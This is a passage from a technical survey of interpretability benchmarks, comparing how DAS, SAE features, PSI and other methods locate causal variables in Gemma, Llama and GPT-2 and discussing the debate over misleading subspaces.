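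This pair is a demanding test because each of those explanations predicts a different number. Only half of the benchmark's addition pairs are random pairs like it. In the other half, the carry changes while the tens digits stay the same, as with the base 17 + 75 and the source 11 + 71. Removing the base's carry changes its answer from 92 to 82. But 82 is also the source's answer, so copying the entire hidden vector could succeed without any carry variable. In Llama, Mueller and colleagues found that swaps at the last token appeared to locate the carry in the middle layers on these pairs, but failed completely on random pairs. The features had probably held the tens digit of the answer.

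The multiple-choice algorithm finds the position of the correct option, then looks up the letter at that position. Each step gives a variable to look for. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), a later entry to the benchmark, gives an example. The base question asks what colour coconuts are, its options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the second option is correct. In the source question, the labels are K, B, Q and D, and the fourth option is correct. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer A, the base's fourth label. Replacing the answer letter instead should make it answer D.

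MIB uses three kinds of pair here. The first changes only the position of the correct option, the second changes only the letters, and the third changes both. Only the third kind fully separates the two variables, and the score is the average over all three. MIB runs the same test on ARC (Easy), a set of school science questions whose answers the model has to know. In the simpler task, the question states the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?").

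### The baselines, and which methods are missing

MIB has five baselines. One swaps the whole hidden vector. Three learn a mask that selects what to swap from a ready-made set of features: coordinates, principal components or SAE features. The SAEs come from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and swapping their features keeps the base's reconstruction error. The fifth is DAS, whose subspace has 16 dimensions for the option's position and for the carry, half as many dimensions as the hidden vector for the answer letter, and an eighth as many for the city attributes.

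The masks, like DAS, train on roughly the quantity that the test measures, but they can only choose among features that already exist.

MIB's baselines don't include linear probes or steering directions, though its format would allow them. Its results therefore don't show whether CausalGym's ranking, in which the probe overtook DAS once the control was subtracted, holds for newer models and other variables. MIB also has no counterpart to CausalGym's control with arbitrary answers, and its variable track originally had no random control.

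For most tasks, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions in every layer and kept the best one. They report the mean score over all layers and the score of the best layer. A method that finds the variable at many depths gets a higher mean, while the best-layer score measures only its peak performance.

### The scores

The published versions of the MIB paper give different scores for addition. According to Muratore and Mathis, the latest version differs from the conference proceedings only in those scores, and is the one they could reproduce from the released code. The table below uses the latest version's figures, which Arad and colleagues also quote. Each cell gives the mean over layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets. The last column is a baseline that Muratore and Mathis added by swapping a random subspace, the same size as the DAS one, at the same sites.

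| Variable and model | Whole vector | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | DAS | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option position, Gemma | 44 (77) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 77 (93) | 33 (33) |
| Option position, Llama | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) | 33 (33) |
| Answer letter, Gemma | 61 (100) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 95 (97) | 19 (28) |
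| Answer letter, Llama | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) | 16 (31) |
| Continent, Gemma | 48 (62) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 75 (85) | 61 (62) |
| Continent, Llama | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) | 62 (62) |
| Country, Gemma | 49 (57) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 57 (67) | 50 (51) |
| Country, Llama | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) | 51 (51) |
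| Language, Gemma | 45 (56) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 62 (70) | 55 (55) |
| Language, Llama | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) | 56 (57) |
| Carry, Gemma | 29 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) | 26 (26) |
| Carry, Llama | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) | 26 (26) |

DAS has the highest mean in every row except the carry in Gemma. The results on the science questions are similar. For the option's position, DAS averages 76 in Gemma and 74 in Llama, compared with 63 and 69 for coordinates, 64 and 72 for principal components, and 54 and 55 for SAE features.

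The floor, which is the score for doing nothing, affects how to interpret some of these scores, and it depends mostly on the choice of pairs. For the option's position, doing nothing is right on one of the three kinds of pair, where only the letters differ, so the floor is 33%. For the carry, doing nothing is right on about half of the random pairs and none of the others, so the floor is about 25%. For the city attributes, half of the questions ask about an attribute that the swap should leave alone, and some of the remaining pairs share a value, so the floor is between 50% and 62%.

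Most of the RAVEL results in MIB look weak compared with the random subspace. The mean scores for SAE features are at most 3 points above it, and below it for country and language. Coordinates are at most 6 points above it. DAS is 7 points above it for country and language and 13 or 14 for continent. These effects are real, but a mean of 75 for continent is far from a clean separation when a random subspace gets 61.

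The best-layer score for the answer letter is a weak test. Copying the whole hidden vector at the last token of the last layer copies the answer itself, so the whole-vector baseline scores 100. The mean scores are more informative for this variable because they show whether a method can separate the letter from the position earlier in the network.

Small differences on the simpler multiple-choice task mean little. Muratore and Mathis had 122 usable test pairs for Gemma, so each pair accounted for 0.8 points of accuracy. At 90% accuracy, sampling error alone is nearly 3 points, even if the pairs are independent.

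### Why SAE features did no better than coordinates

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features fail to improve on coordinates, but their scores support a stronger conclusion. Across the two multiple-choice tasks, the city attributes, and the carry, 16 combinations of variable and model have a score for both methods. The SAE mean is lower in all 16, by 1 to 14 points. At the best layer, the SAE scores higher in three, each by one point.

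Poor dictionaries are a less plausible explanation for the SAEs' weak results here than in RAVEL and GPT-2 small, because Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are large public collections built for general use. Poor feature selection is also a less plausible explanation, because the same masking procedure chose both the coordinates and the SAE features by the effect of swapping them.

The SAE mask has more switches to set, and 110 training questions may be too few to set them well. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the same shortage of data hurt the principal components on this task. On the science questions, which have 2,251 training examples, the principal components catch up with coordinates, but the SAE features still trail them by 9 to 14 points. A lack of data therefore can't fully explain the SAE features' lower scores.

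Reconstruction error probably explains another part of the SAEs' lower scores. At the last token of the last layer, a mask that switched on every SAE feature would copy the source's answer, except that the base's reconstruction error would remain. Whole-vector swaps score 100 for the answer letter in both multiple-choice tasks, while the best SAE layer reaches 90 and 89 in Gemma and 99 and 94 in Llama. Either the mask training failed to find this easy solution, or the remaining error was enough to make some answers wrong.

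The comparison also favours methods that can work with distributed information. If the position of the correct option is spread over hundreds of SAE features, a small selection of features will not capture it, and a large one will include other information. Information can be spread over coordinates too, but a mask on coordinates did better than one on SAE features. So the SAE basis, though it may be easier for people to interpret, gave no advantage in isolating these variables. SAEs are mostly meant for finding variables that nobody has thought of, which MIB doesn't test because every variable in the benchmark was named in advance.

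### The carry in Gemma

The carry was the hardest variable for every method. Mueller and colleagues call the Gemma results chance-level and see only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a way that no linear subspace captures. They attribute the difference between the two models to tokenization, since a multi-digit number is one token in Llama but a separate token for each digit in Gemma.

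In Gemma, DAS scores 35 at its best layer, no higher than swapping the whole vector does. The masks score 43 or 44, well above the random subspace's 26. But a method that copied the tens digit of the answer could score around 50, by getting most of the pairs with matching tens digits right and almost none of the random pairs. So the masks' scores aren't evidence of a carry variable. DAS's best score in Llama, 65, is harder to explain this way, though it is still far below what a clean swap would score.

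The benchmark's scoring rule also lowers Gemma's scores. Muratore and Mathis tested their own subspace at layer 19 by two rules. It scored 46.3% under the benchmark's rule, which lets the model write freely and checks the number. The second rule checks only which of two sums the model prefers after the swap, the one with the carry or the one without it. The subspace scored 71.3% by this rule, against 50% for guessing. So the swap shifted the model's preference, but the model often wrote a number that was neither of the two. Gemma writes an answer as several tokens, and one wrong digit is enough to fail the pair.

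A low score on this task can therefore mean at least three things: the model doesn't represent the variable, the featurizer can't isolate it, or the swap changes it but something later in the answer goes wrong. Interchange accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. MIB's formula assumes a particular algorithm, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not implement it in that form.

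### More flexible featurizers

The 2025 shared task of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited entries to both tracks. One team entered the causal variable track with two extensions of DAS. One is a non-linear featurizer that adds a small MLP to the stage that mixes the features. The other, a simpler version the team calls orthogonal, drops the MLP and passes the features only through tanh, which compresses large values.

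The next table compares their scores with those of DAS and Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), Muratore and Mathis's method. A dash means nobody has reported a score.

| Variable and model | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option position, Llama | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) | 80 (91) |
| Option position, Qwen | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) | 75 (100) |
| Answer letter, Llama | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) | 98 (100) |
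| Answer letter, Qwen | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) | 92 (98) |
| Continent, Llama | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) | 64 (77) |
| Country, Llama | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) | 54 (63) |
| Language, Llama | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) | 60 (67) |
| Carry, Llama | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – | 52 (64) |

The two featurizers gain 8 to 12 points over DAS on the city attributes, at most 4 on multiple choice, and nothing on the carry. If the carry was hard to find because the model stores it non-linearly, the tanh did not help.

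Arad and colleagues warn that the gains may be misleading. They cite theoretical work showing that non-linear featurizers are expressive enough to locate potentially any feature, including ones the model doesn't have, much as a probe with enough capacity can memorise its labels. They call for further controls to check that a featurizer has isolated something in the model rather than learned the variable itself.

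However, Arad and colleagues also write that they apply the non-linear featurizer's MLP only during training. Taken literally, this would leave an ordinary linear subspace at test time, and the gain would mean that standard DAS had missed a better linear subspace. This is quite possible because Mueller and colleagues did not search the baselines' settings exhaustively. The orthogonal version did as well as the more expressive one nearly everywhere, which also suggests that the training procedure mattered more than the added capacity. Running DAS for longer, with several random starts, would help show whether it had missed a better subspace.

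### Regions instead of directions

All the baselines use directions that mean the same thing everywhere in the space of hidden vectors. In February 2026, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, tried a dictionary of regions instead, using an older statistical model, the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). The model assumes that each hidden vector h comes from one of K regions:

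h = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the centre of region k, the columns of W_k are the few directions in which vectors in that region mostly vary, z holds the position along them, and ε is noise. Given a new hidden vector, MFA computes the probability R_k(h) that it belongs to each region and its estimated position ẑ_k inside that region. It then rebuilds the vector as

h ≈ Σ_k R_k(h) (μ_k + W_k ẑ_k)

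The features are the probabilities and the positions weighted by them. Shafran and colleagues fitted models to 100 million hidden vectors from Gemma and Llama, using 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions with ten directions each. One region in Llama covers films, and its directions separate the genres. A much narrower region covers the token "National", and its directions track the token's context.

On MIB, they report that MFA beats large SAEs, beats masking on 5 of 8 tasks across the two models, and is often competitive with DAS. They fitted MFA at two layers of each model, whereas MIB averages over all layers, so this count can't be compared directly with the figures above.

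Fitting MFA, like fitting an SAE, requires no labels, yet MFA often did better than the masks that outperformed SAE features. SAE features may therefore trail the masks on this benchmark because of the kind of dictionary they use, and other unsupervised methods may be capable of more. MFA is also non-linear in h, through R_k(h). But its map is fixed before any causal variable is introduced, so it has less opportunity to learn the variable from the labels than a featurizer trained on the predicted answers.

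### Replacing the algorithm with a list of answers

Muratore and Mathis observed that the formula for interchange accuracy uses nothing from the high-level algorithm except its final answer. With PSI, the researcher therefore writes a list of the answers that the variable could produce and a rule for how a swap should change them, instead of a working algorithm. For the option's position, the list is the question's own four labels in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's position. For the carry in 47 + 28, the list is 75 and 65. Writing that list requires knowing how to add, so PSI saves the researcher little work in this case.

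PSI takes its training target from the model's output probabilities. Suppose that on the coconut question the model gives the label C a probability of 0.70 and the other three labels 0.05 each. Dividing by their total, 0.85, gives the target (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). PSI trains a subspace so that, after a swap, the base run distributes probability over its own four labels as the source run did over its labels. It uses the same linear swap as DAS and a subspace of the same size, but differs mainly in taking its targets from the model and pairing prompts at random.

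Across the multiple-choice tasks and addition, PSI's best layer equals or beats DAS's in 10 of 12 cases and trails by about a point in the other two. On the city attributes, it trails in all six cases. Muratore and Mathis attribute this to PSI's training target. For continent, the model's top-ranked entry in the list was correct on only 43.8% of prompts, so PSI was often training towards an unclear or wrong answer.

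PSI had more training and more prompts than the published DAS baseline. To remove this difference, Muratore and Mathis retrained both methods for the option's position at one site in Gemma (layer 17, last token), with 768 updates each and the same number of training examples. DAS scored 91.7% over three random starts. PSI scored between 89.0% and 92.0%, depending on how its loss treated probability outside the list. Given the spread between runs, the two methods tied. This suggests that a small lead on the leaderboard may reflect the training budget more than the method.

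DAS and PSI tie on average, but not on every type of pair. When only the position changed, both methods were right every time. When the position and letters both changed, DAS scored 85.6% and the standard version of PSI scored 79.3%. Muratore and Mathis also tested a harder subset of 44 pairs without filtering out the model's mistakes, where DAS scored 77.3% and PSI 66.7%. These samples are small, but they contain the pairs that best separate the position from the letter, and averaging them with the other pairs makes the gap between the methods look smaller.

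### What the labels buy

Ordinary DAS training uses two kinds of supervision, a chosen source for each base and the correct answer after each swap. At the same site in Gemma, Muratore and Mathis varied these two kinds of supervision separately while keeping the rest of the training fixed. With chosen pairs and correct answers, accuracy was 91.4%. Shuffling the sources among the bases lowered it to 90.1%. With the model's own distribution as the target, shuffling changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, to 89.9%.

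The variety of sources mattered more. Accuracy fell to 84.2% when the sources had to come from the same 108 prompts as the bases, and rose to 90.8% when both could come from all 383 usable prompts. So at least for this variable, a carefully built set of pairs helped mostly because it supplied many different sources. A comparison between two methods can therefore be unfair even when both train on the same number of pairs, if one sees fewer distinct inputs.

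Muratore and Mathis also tested something that MIB doesn't, by taking subspaces trained on questions with capital letters as labels and applying them, without retraining, to questions with other labels. When both questions had lowercase letters, every swap gave the right answer. When the source had digits and the base had capital letters, 92% to 96% of swaps did, which is good evidence that the subspace holds the position itself and not the letter. With the label types reversed, only 45% to 49% of swaps worked, although the model answered 95% of questions with digit labels correctly. The model must be relying partly on something outside the subspace for those questions. PSI and DAS gave similar results in all these tests.

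### Correct answers or the model's own

MIB discards wrong answers, and trains and scores only with correct ones. Muratore and Mathis kept the wrong answers. They trained subspaces on 2,241 science questions, of which Gemma answers 79.7% correctly, and compared four training targets. They then made swaps within 589 pairs of new questions and checked whether the base run gave the answer that the model had preferred on the source question. In 111 of the pairs, that answer was wrong.

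| Training target | Follows the source, all pairs | Follows the source, model wrong on it | MIB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's distribution (PSI) | 94.8 | 85.9 | 70.0 |
| Its top answer at its actual probability, the rest spread evenly | 95.2 | 84.7 | 70.0 |
| Its top answer only | 92.9 | 79.3 | 68.3 |
| The correct answer | 92.4 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| No swap | 25.6 | 30.6 | – |

Suppose that the correct option is the third but the model picks the second. Its hidden vector then encodes "second", so a swap transfers "second". Training with the correct answer pushes the subspace to produce "third" from this state, which fits it to the task rather than to the model. In the third column, the subspace trained on correct answers therefore follows the model only 72.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% for PSI's. Most of PSI's advantage comes from keeping the model's level of confidence, since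 the second target does nearly as well as the full distribution.

By MIB's own score the order is reversed, and training on correct answers leads by 1.4 points. That lead is about the size of the variation between runs, so it may be noise. MIB could hardly have shown the opposite, because it tests only on questions the model gets right and compares the output with the correct answer. It therefore can't detect when a subspace misrepresents the model's mistakes, which are the cases that matter for understanding why a model goes wrong.

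### Setting a variable without a source

A swap can only give the base input a value that some other input has. Muratore and Mathis also trained a controller that takes a requested answer and computes a change inside the subspace, without a source input. When they trained the subspace and controller together for the option's position in Gemma, the model gave the requested answer on 94.8% of new questions. When they attached the same controller to a subspace of equal size that was already fixed, the model gave the requested answer on 81.7% of new questions with DAS, 83.9% with principal components and 34.2% with a random subspace.

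DAS was clearly better than principal components at swapping this variable (93% against 81% at the best layers in MIB), but it had no advantage at setting the variable directly. Training for both purposes raised the success of requests by 7.9 points but lowered interchange accuracy by 1.9 points.

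## The indirect-object task and the dispute over misleading subspaces

DAS had the highest scores on most of MIB's variables. But a method that trains on the model's output could find a direction that changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Researchers have argued about this since 2023, mostly over the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small.

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object, and the model has to avoid John, who is named twice. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this ability to 26 attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Four of them, the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, write a signal at the last token that depends mainly on whether the repeated name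 came first or second in the opening clause. The Name Mover heads, in layers 9 to 11, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this account.

Even a partly known circuit helps researchers test other methods, because it indicates where a variable should and shouldn't be. The position of the repeated name should be in the hidden vector after layer 8, between the two groups of heads, but not in the layer-8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues found to contribute little. Researchers also still use the task because the answer is a single token and they can change the names or their order without changing the rest of the sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study sparse features, with GPT-2 small getting 79.7% of the prompts right, and MIB includes it too.

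A circuit account usually assumes that one head's effect stays the same when another head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this assumption for a link between the S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads. They measured how much replacing a Name Mover head's output changes the answer, then repeated the measurement after changing an S-Inhibition head upstream. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They treat the result as exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

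### How a swap can work by the wrong route

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that a swap can succeed by combining two directions, even though swapping either one alone would fail. The first, which they call disconnected, varies with the input but doesn't affect later parts of the model. The second, which they call dormant, would change the output if its value changed, but it has the same value on every input.

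Two coordinates are enough to show this. Let the first be disconnected and the second dormant, so that the output is simply h2. The base input gives the hidden vector (−1, 0) and the source gives (1, 0). Both outputs are 0. Now swap along the unit vector u = (1, 1)/√2. The source's value along u is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2, so

h' = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

| Part swapped | New hidden vector | Output |
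|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction u | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole hidden vector | (1, 0) | 0 |

The difference in the first coordinate sets the size of the edit, which also changes the second coordinate. If the direction u makes an angle α with the first coordinate axis, the output changes by 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A method that searches for the largest effect will therefore give the two directions equal weight.

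### The experiments on GPT-2

An MLP layer has many disconnected directions, along which changes to its activations have no effect on later computation. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes its output to a 768-dimensional hidden vector, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction for the position of the repeated name, once in the neurons of the layer-8 MLP and once in the hidden vector after layer 8. The base and source in each pair were the same sentence with the two names in the opposite order. A successful swap should make the model choose the repeated name. They measured how much the swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, as a percentage of the original difference between the two names' log-probabilities. A 100% drop brings the average difference to zero, and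 a larger drop reverses the model's average preference.

| Part swapped, at the last token | Drop in preference | Answer flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Layer-8 MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Hidden vector after layer 8, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Hidden vector after layer 8, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
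| The same, without the part that Name Mover heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping only the learned direction in the MLP removes almost half of the model's preference, but swapping all of the neurons slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed. The direction learned in the hidden vector keeps most of its effect under the same test. This direction is also close to the one that most strongly shifts the Name Mover heads' attention between the two names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

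Overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used a new template with new names, objects and places. Restricting DAS to one dimension doesn't explain it either. With 100 dimensions, the drop in the MLP rose to 62%, and Makelov and colleagues report that the disconnected part mattered slightly more.

Makelov and colleagues' most informative control used an MLP with random weights. They fed it the same input as the real MLP, trained DAS on its neurons, and added the change caused by the swap to the real MLP's output. This had a larger effect than the direction in the real MLP. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, but its neurons still varied with the position signal because its input did. They therefore expect to find such a direction in any MLP between two heads that exchange a signal.

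They found the same pattern in factual recall with GPT2-XL, a larger model. They tried to make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by replacing the activation along one direction with its value from the run on "The Colosseum is in". This often worked, but not after they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

This could explain why ROME can change a stored fact by editing layers where the fact does not appear to be stored, as Hase and colleagues had found. ROME makes a small edit to one MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 this edit is close to an intervention along a single direction, and that this intervention, too, depends on the direction's disconnected part. A ROME edit can therefore succeed by opening a new path through the MLP.

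### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how the network works, which a method should be able to discover.

Wu and colleagues first argue from a toy network in the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h2 + h3, which equals x. Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. Swapping h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and also outputs 5. Makelov and colleagues regard h3 as the faithful direction and the second direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues then remove the disconnected part of h3, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this vector gives only 1.8, so the faithful direction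 fails the test too.

That figure depends on the length of the vector. A swap along a vector shorter than one makes too small a change, and Makelov and colleagues rescaled theirs to length one. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss worse, but it removes the loss and returns the output to 5. The test still can't tell the two directions apart in this network, because what remains of the illusory one points the same way and also gives 5. The toy example is therefore a poor illustration of the test, but we can infer little from it about the GPT-2 result. Swapping all three hidden values in the toy network also gives 5, whereas swapping the whole MLP in GPT-2 did nothing useful.

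Wu and colleagues have a better general point. Later layers need not read every direction in which the inputs make a layer's activations vary, so an ordinary direction can have a large disconnected part. This fits the earlier example with noise, where reading and writing a variable needed different directions.

They also argue that the MLP experiment found nothing, because only 4.2% of the swaps flipped the answer, whereas DAS often reaches about 85% in their own work. The preference for the right name can drop by a large percentage when nothing important has changed. If the name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the drop is about 50%. On the test sentences, though, GPT-2 small favoured the right name by about 27 to 1 on average, and a drop of 46.7% would reduce this to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads share the position signal, so one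 component may matter without being able to flip the answer alone.

The objection to the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. The experiment shows that DAS can easily force an answer through an MLP, but a DAS study that tested on new facts might not have the same problem.

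When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the name task, their results agreed with the circuit. Interchange accuracy was about 70% in the hidden vector after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP neurons, so by this measure DAS did not give a misleading result for this MLP. The output of the layer-8 attention block reached 48%, but no single head in that layer scored above zero. Leaving out heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified, lowered accuracy the most, yet together these two heads reached less than 20%.

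### What remains of the objection

The whole-MLP swap and the random MLP are still evidence against the learned direction, and neither depends on the disputed test. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could instead contain two position signals that normally cancel. They consider this unlikely because a random MLP gives the same result and they expect exact cancellation to be rare.

The cancellation follows from simple algebra. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole, as long as the output responds roughly linearly. In the two-coordinate example, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by +1 and swapping along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −1, which sum to 0, the effect of swapping the whole vector. If the rule holds approximately in GPT-2's MLP, the learned direction's 46.7%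 and the whole's −8% imply that the rest contributes about −55%. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, so the larger effect doesn't show that the part represents the variable more cleanly.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to DAS's training objective. The usual loss keeps falling as the effect grows, even after the swap has changed the output as much as replacing the entire input would. In a movie-review task on six small models, swapping one learned direction just before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the input. They then trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, penalising both larger and smaller effects. Across fourteen models, this brought the effect close to the target. Earlier in the network, DAS with the usual loss had a larger effect than the whole-vector swap at most sites, including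 some where the whole-vector swap had no significant effect.

This affects how to read the GPT-2 table, because Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS to shift the preference as far as possible. The direction they accept as faithful overshoots too, with 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole hidden vector. They advise using DAS on the hidden vector, through which all the information at that token has to pass. Doing so makes a false location less likely but doesn't make the size of the effect trustworthy. CausalGym's raw scores had the same pattern. Probes and mean differences aren't fitted to the effect of a swap, so the fitting can't reward overshooting in this way.

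The objection therefore still holds in a narrower form, which is that a strong effect from a learned direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that site. But this doesn't mean DAS directions are usually misleading, and on this task DAS found the position signal where the circuit predicts it.

### Supervised dictionaries as a reference for SAEs

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used the same task to evaluate SAEs in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. An SAE's features may fail to control the model because the SAE is poor, or because no dictionary's features could control it. To distinguish these cases, the researchers first used labels to build a good dictionary.

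They described each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which came first. At each site in the circuit, mostly inside attention heads, they approximated the activation a as

a ≈ ā + u_IO + u_S + u_Pos

Here ā is the average activation over all prompts. The vector u_IO for Mary is the average activation over prompts in which Mary is the indirect object, minus ā, and the other vectors are built the same way. These vectors are closely related to the mean-difference direction. Simple averages work because names and positions vary independently in the dataset. Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting the vectors jointly by regression when attributes are correlated.

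To change Mary to Anna, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's:

a' = a − u_IO(Mary) + u_IO(Anna)

They compared this dictionary with task-specific SAEs, which were trained only on sentences from the task, and with full-distribution SAEs, which were trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

The approximation test measures whether the reconstructed activations are enough for the model to do the task, and whether removing them does as much damage as replacing the activations with their average. The supervised dictionary did well with only three active features per activation. The task-specific SAEs were clearly worse but still usable, and the full-distribution SAEs were even worse.

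For the control test, Makelov and colleagues took activations from a second prompt that differed only in the attribute they wanted to change. A search then chose which SAE features to remove from the first prompt's activation and which to add from the second's, to bring the first as close as possible to the second. The search could choose different features for every prompt, so the test did not require an SAE to have a fixed feature for each attribute. An edit succeeded if the model gave the same answer as it did with the second prompt's real activations, so a method got no credit for having a larger effect than the real change.

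Supervised edits, which removed one feature and added one, agreed with the real change more than 80% of the time. Changing the subject's name was often uninformative, since the answer usually stayed the same without any edit. Task-specific SAEs could change the position with up to six features, and could change the indirect object slightly. Full-distribution SAEs often needed 32 or more features for a detectable effect, and sometimes the edit replaced almost everything the SAE had reconstructed.

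As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues also trained task-specific SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary task-specific SAEs, so the control test can detect useful training. But they did about as well as the full-distribution SAEs, so training on web text gave no visible advantage in controlling this task. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, and better-tuned ones might perform better.

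The SAEs did better on the interpretability test, which checked how well the prompts that activate a feature match a description such as "the indirect object is Mary" or "the subject is one of these names and comes first". Both kinds of SAE had many features with good matches, and these features fitted the known roles of the heads. In the task-specific SAEs, edits restricted to well-matched features worked almost as well as unrestricted ones. The full-distribution SAEs also had understandable features, but changing a few of them was not enough to edit an attribute.

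Makelov and colleagues found two reasons why SAE training can miss a useful feature. The first, which they call occlusion, appeared in a Name Mover head that uses both names. Removing either name's information had about the same effect on the output, but the SAEs learned features for many indirect objects and few subjects. The vectors for the indirect objects were slightly longer, and shrinking them led the SAEs to learn more features for the subjects. The loss rewards reconstruction, so a small difference in length can determine which variable gets features even when both affect the output about equally.

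The second is over-splitting. The position has only two values, but the SAEs often spread it over ten or more features, each active on a subset of sentences with no clear meaning. In a toy dataset made of two clusters, an SAE with many suitably placed random features had a lower loss than one with a single feature for each cluster, so the splitting was not just a training failure.

The supervised dictionary is hard to match because the tests score every dictionary on the supervised dictionary's own attributes. Makelov and colleagues also chose those attributes because they worked well, and acknowledge that another description of the task might fit the model equally well. Their results show, for one model and one task, that these sites allowed much better control than the SAEs achieved.

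### Hidden vectors that no input produces

The swap in the two-coordinate example produced (0, 1), although every natural hidden vector had a second coordinate of 0. The new vector had the same length as the original, so a check on length alone would not detect that it was unnatural. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine how often interventions produce vectors outside the natural range and when this matters.

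A swap combines parts that each come from a real input but may never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives the example of hidden vectors that fill a disc of radius 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Swaps are safe only if any natural value of one part can occur with any natural value of the other. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) therefore looks for subspaces that share as little information as possible, and argues that swapping them should avoid the problem Makelov and colleagues described.

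Leaving the natural range doesn't always invalidate a swap. In the toy network with hidden values (x, 0, x), swapping h3 gave (1, 0, 5). No input produces these values, but the mismatch is in h1, which doesn't affect the output. The illusory swap gave (3, 2, 1) and worked only because it changed h2 from 0 to 2. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls the first kind of divergence harmless and the second pernicious, and says the distinction depends on what the researcher is claiming.

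Adding a direction is also a problem because it can create values that neither input had. In an example from the same paper, class A has the hidden vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the small classifier that follows changes its output to A. The change comes from a neuron that computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and is active only when the result is positive. The result is zero or less for all four natural vectors, but 0.5 after the addition, when this is the only active neuron.

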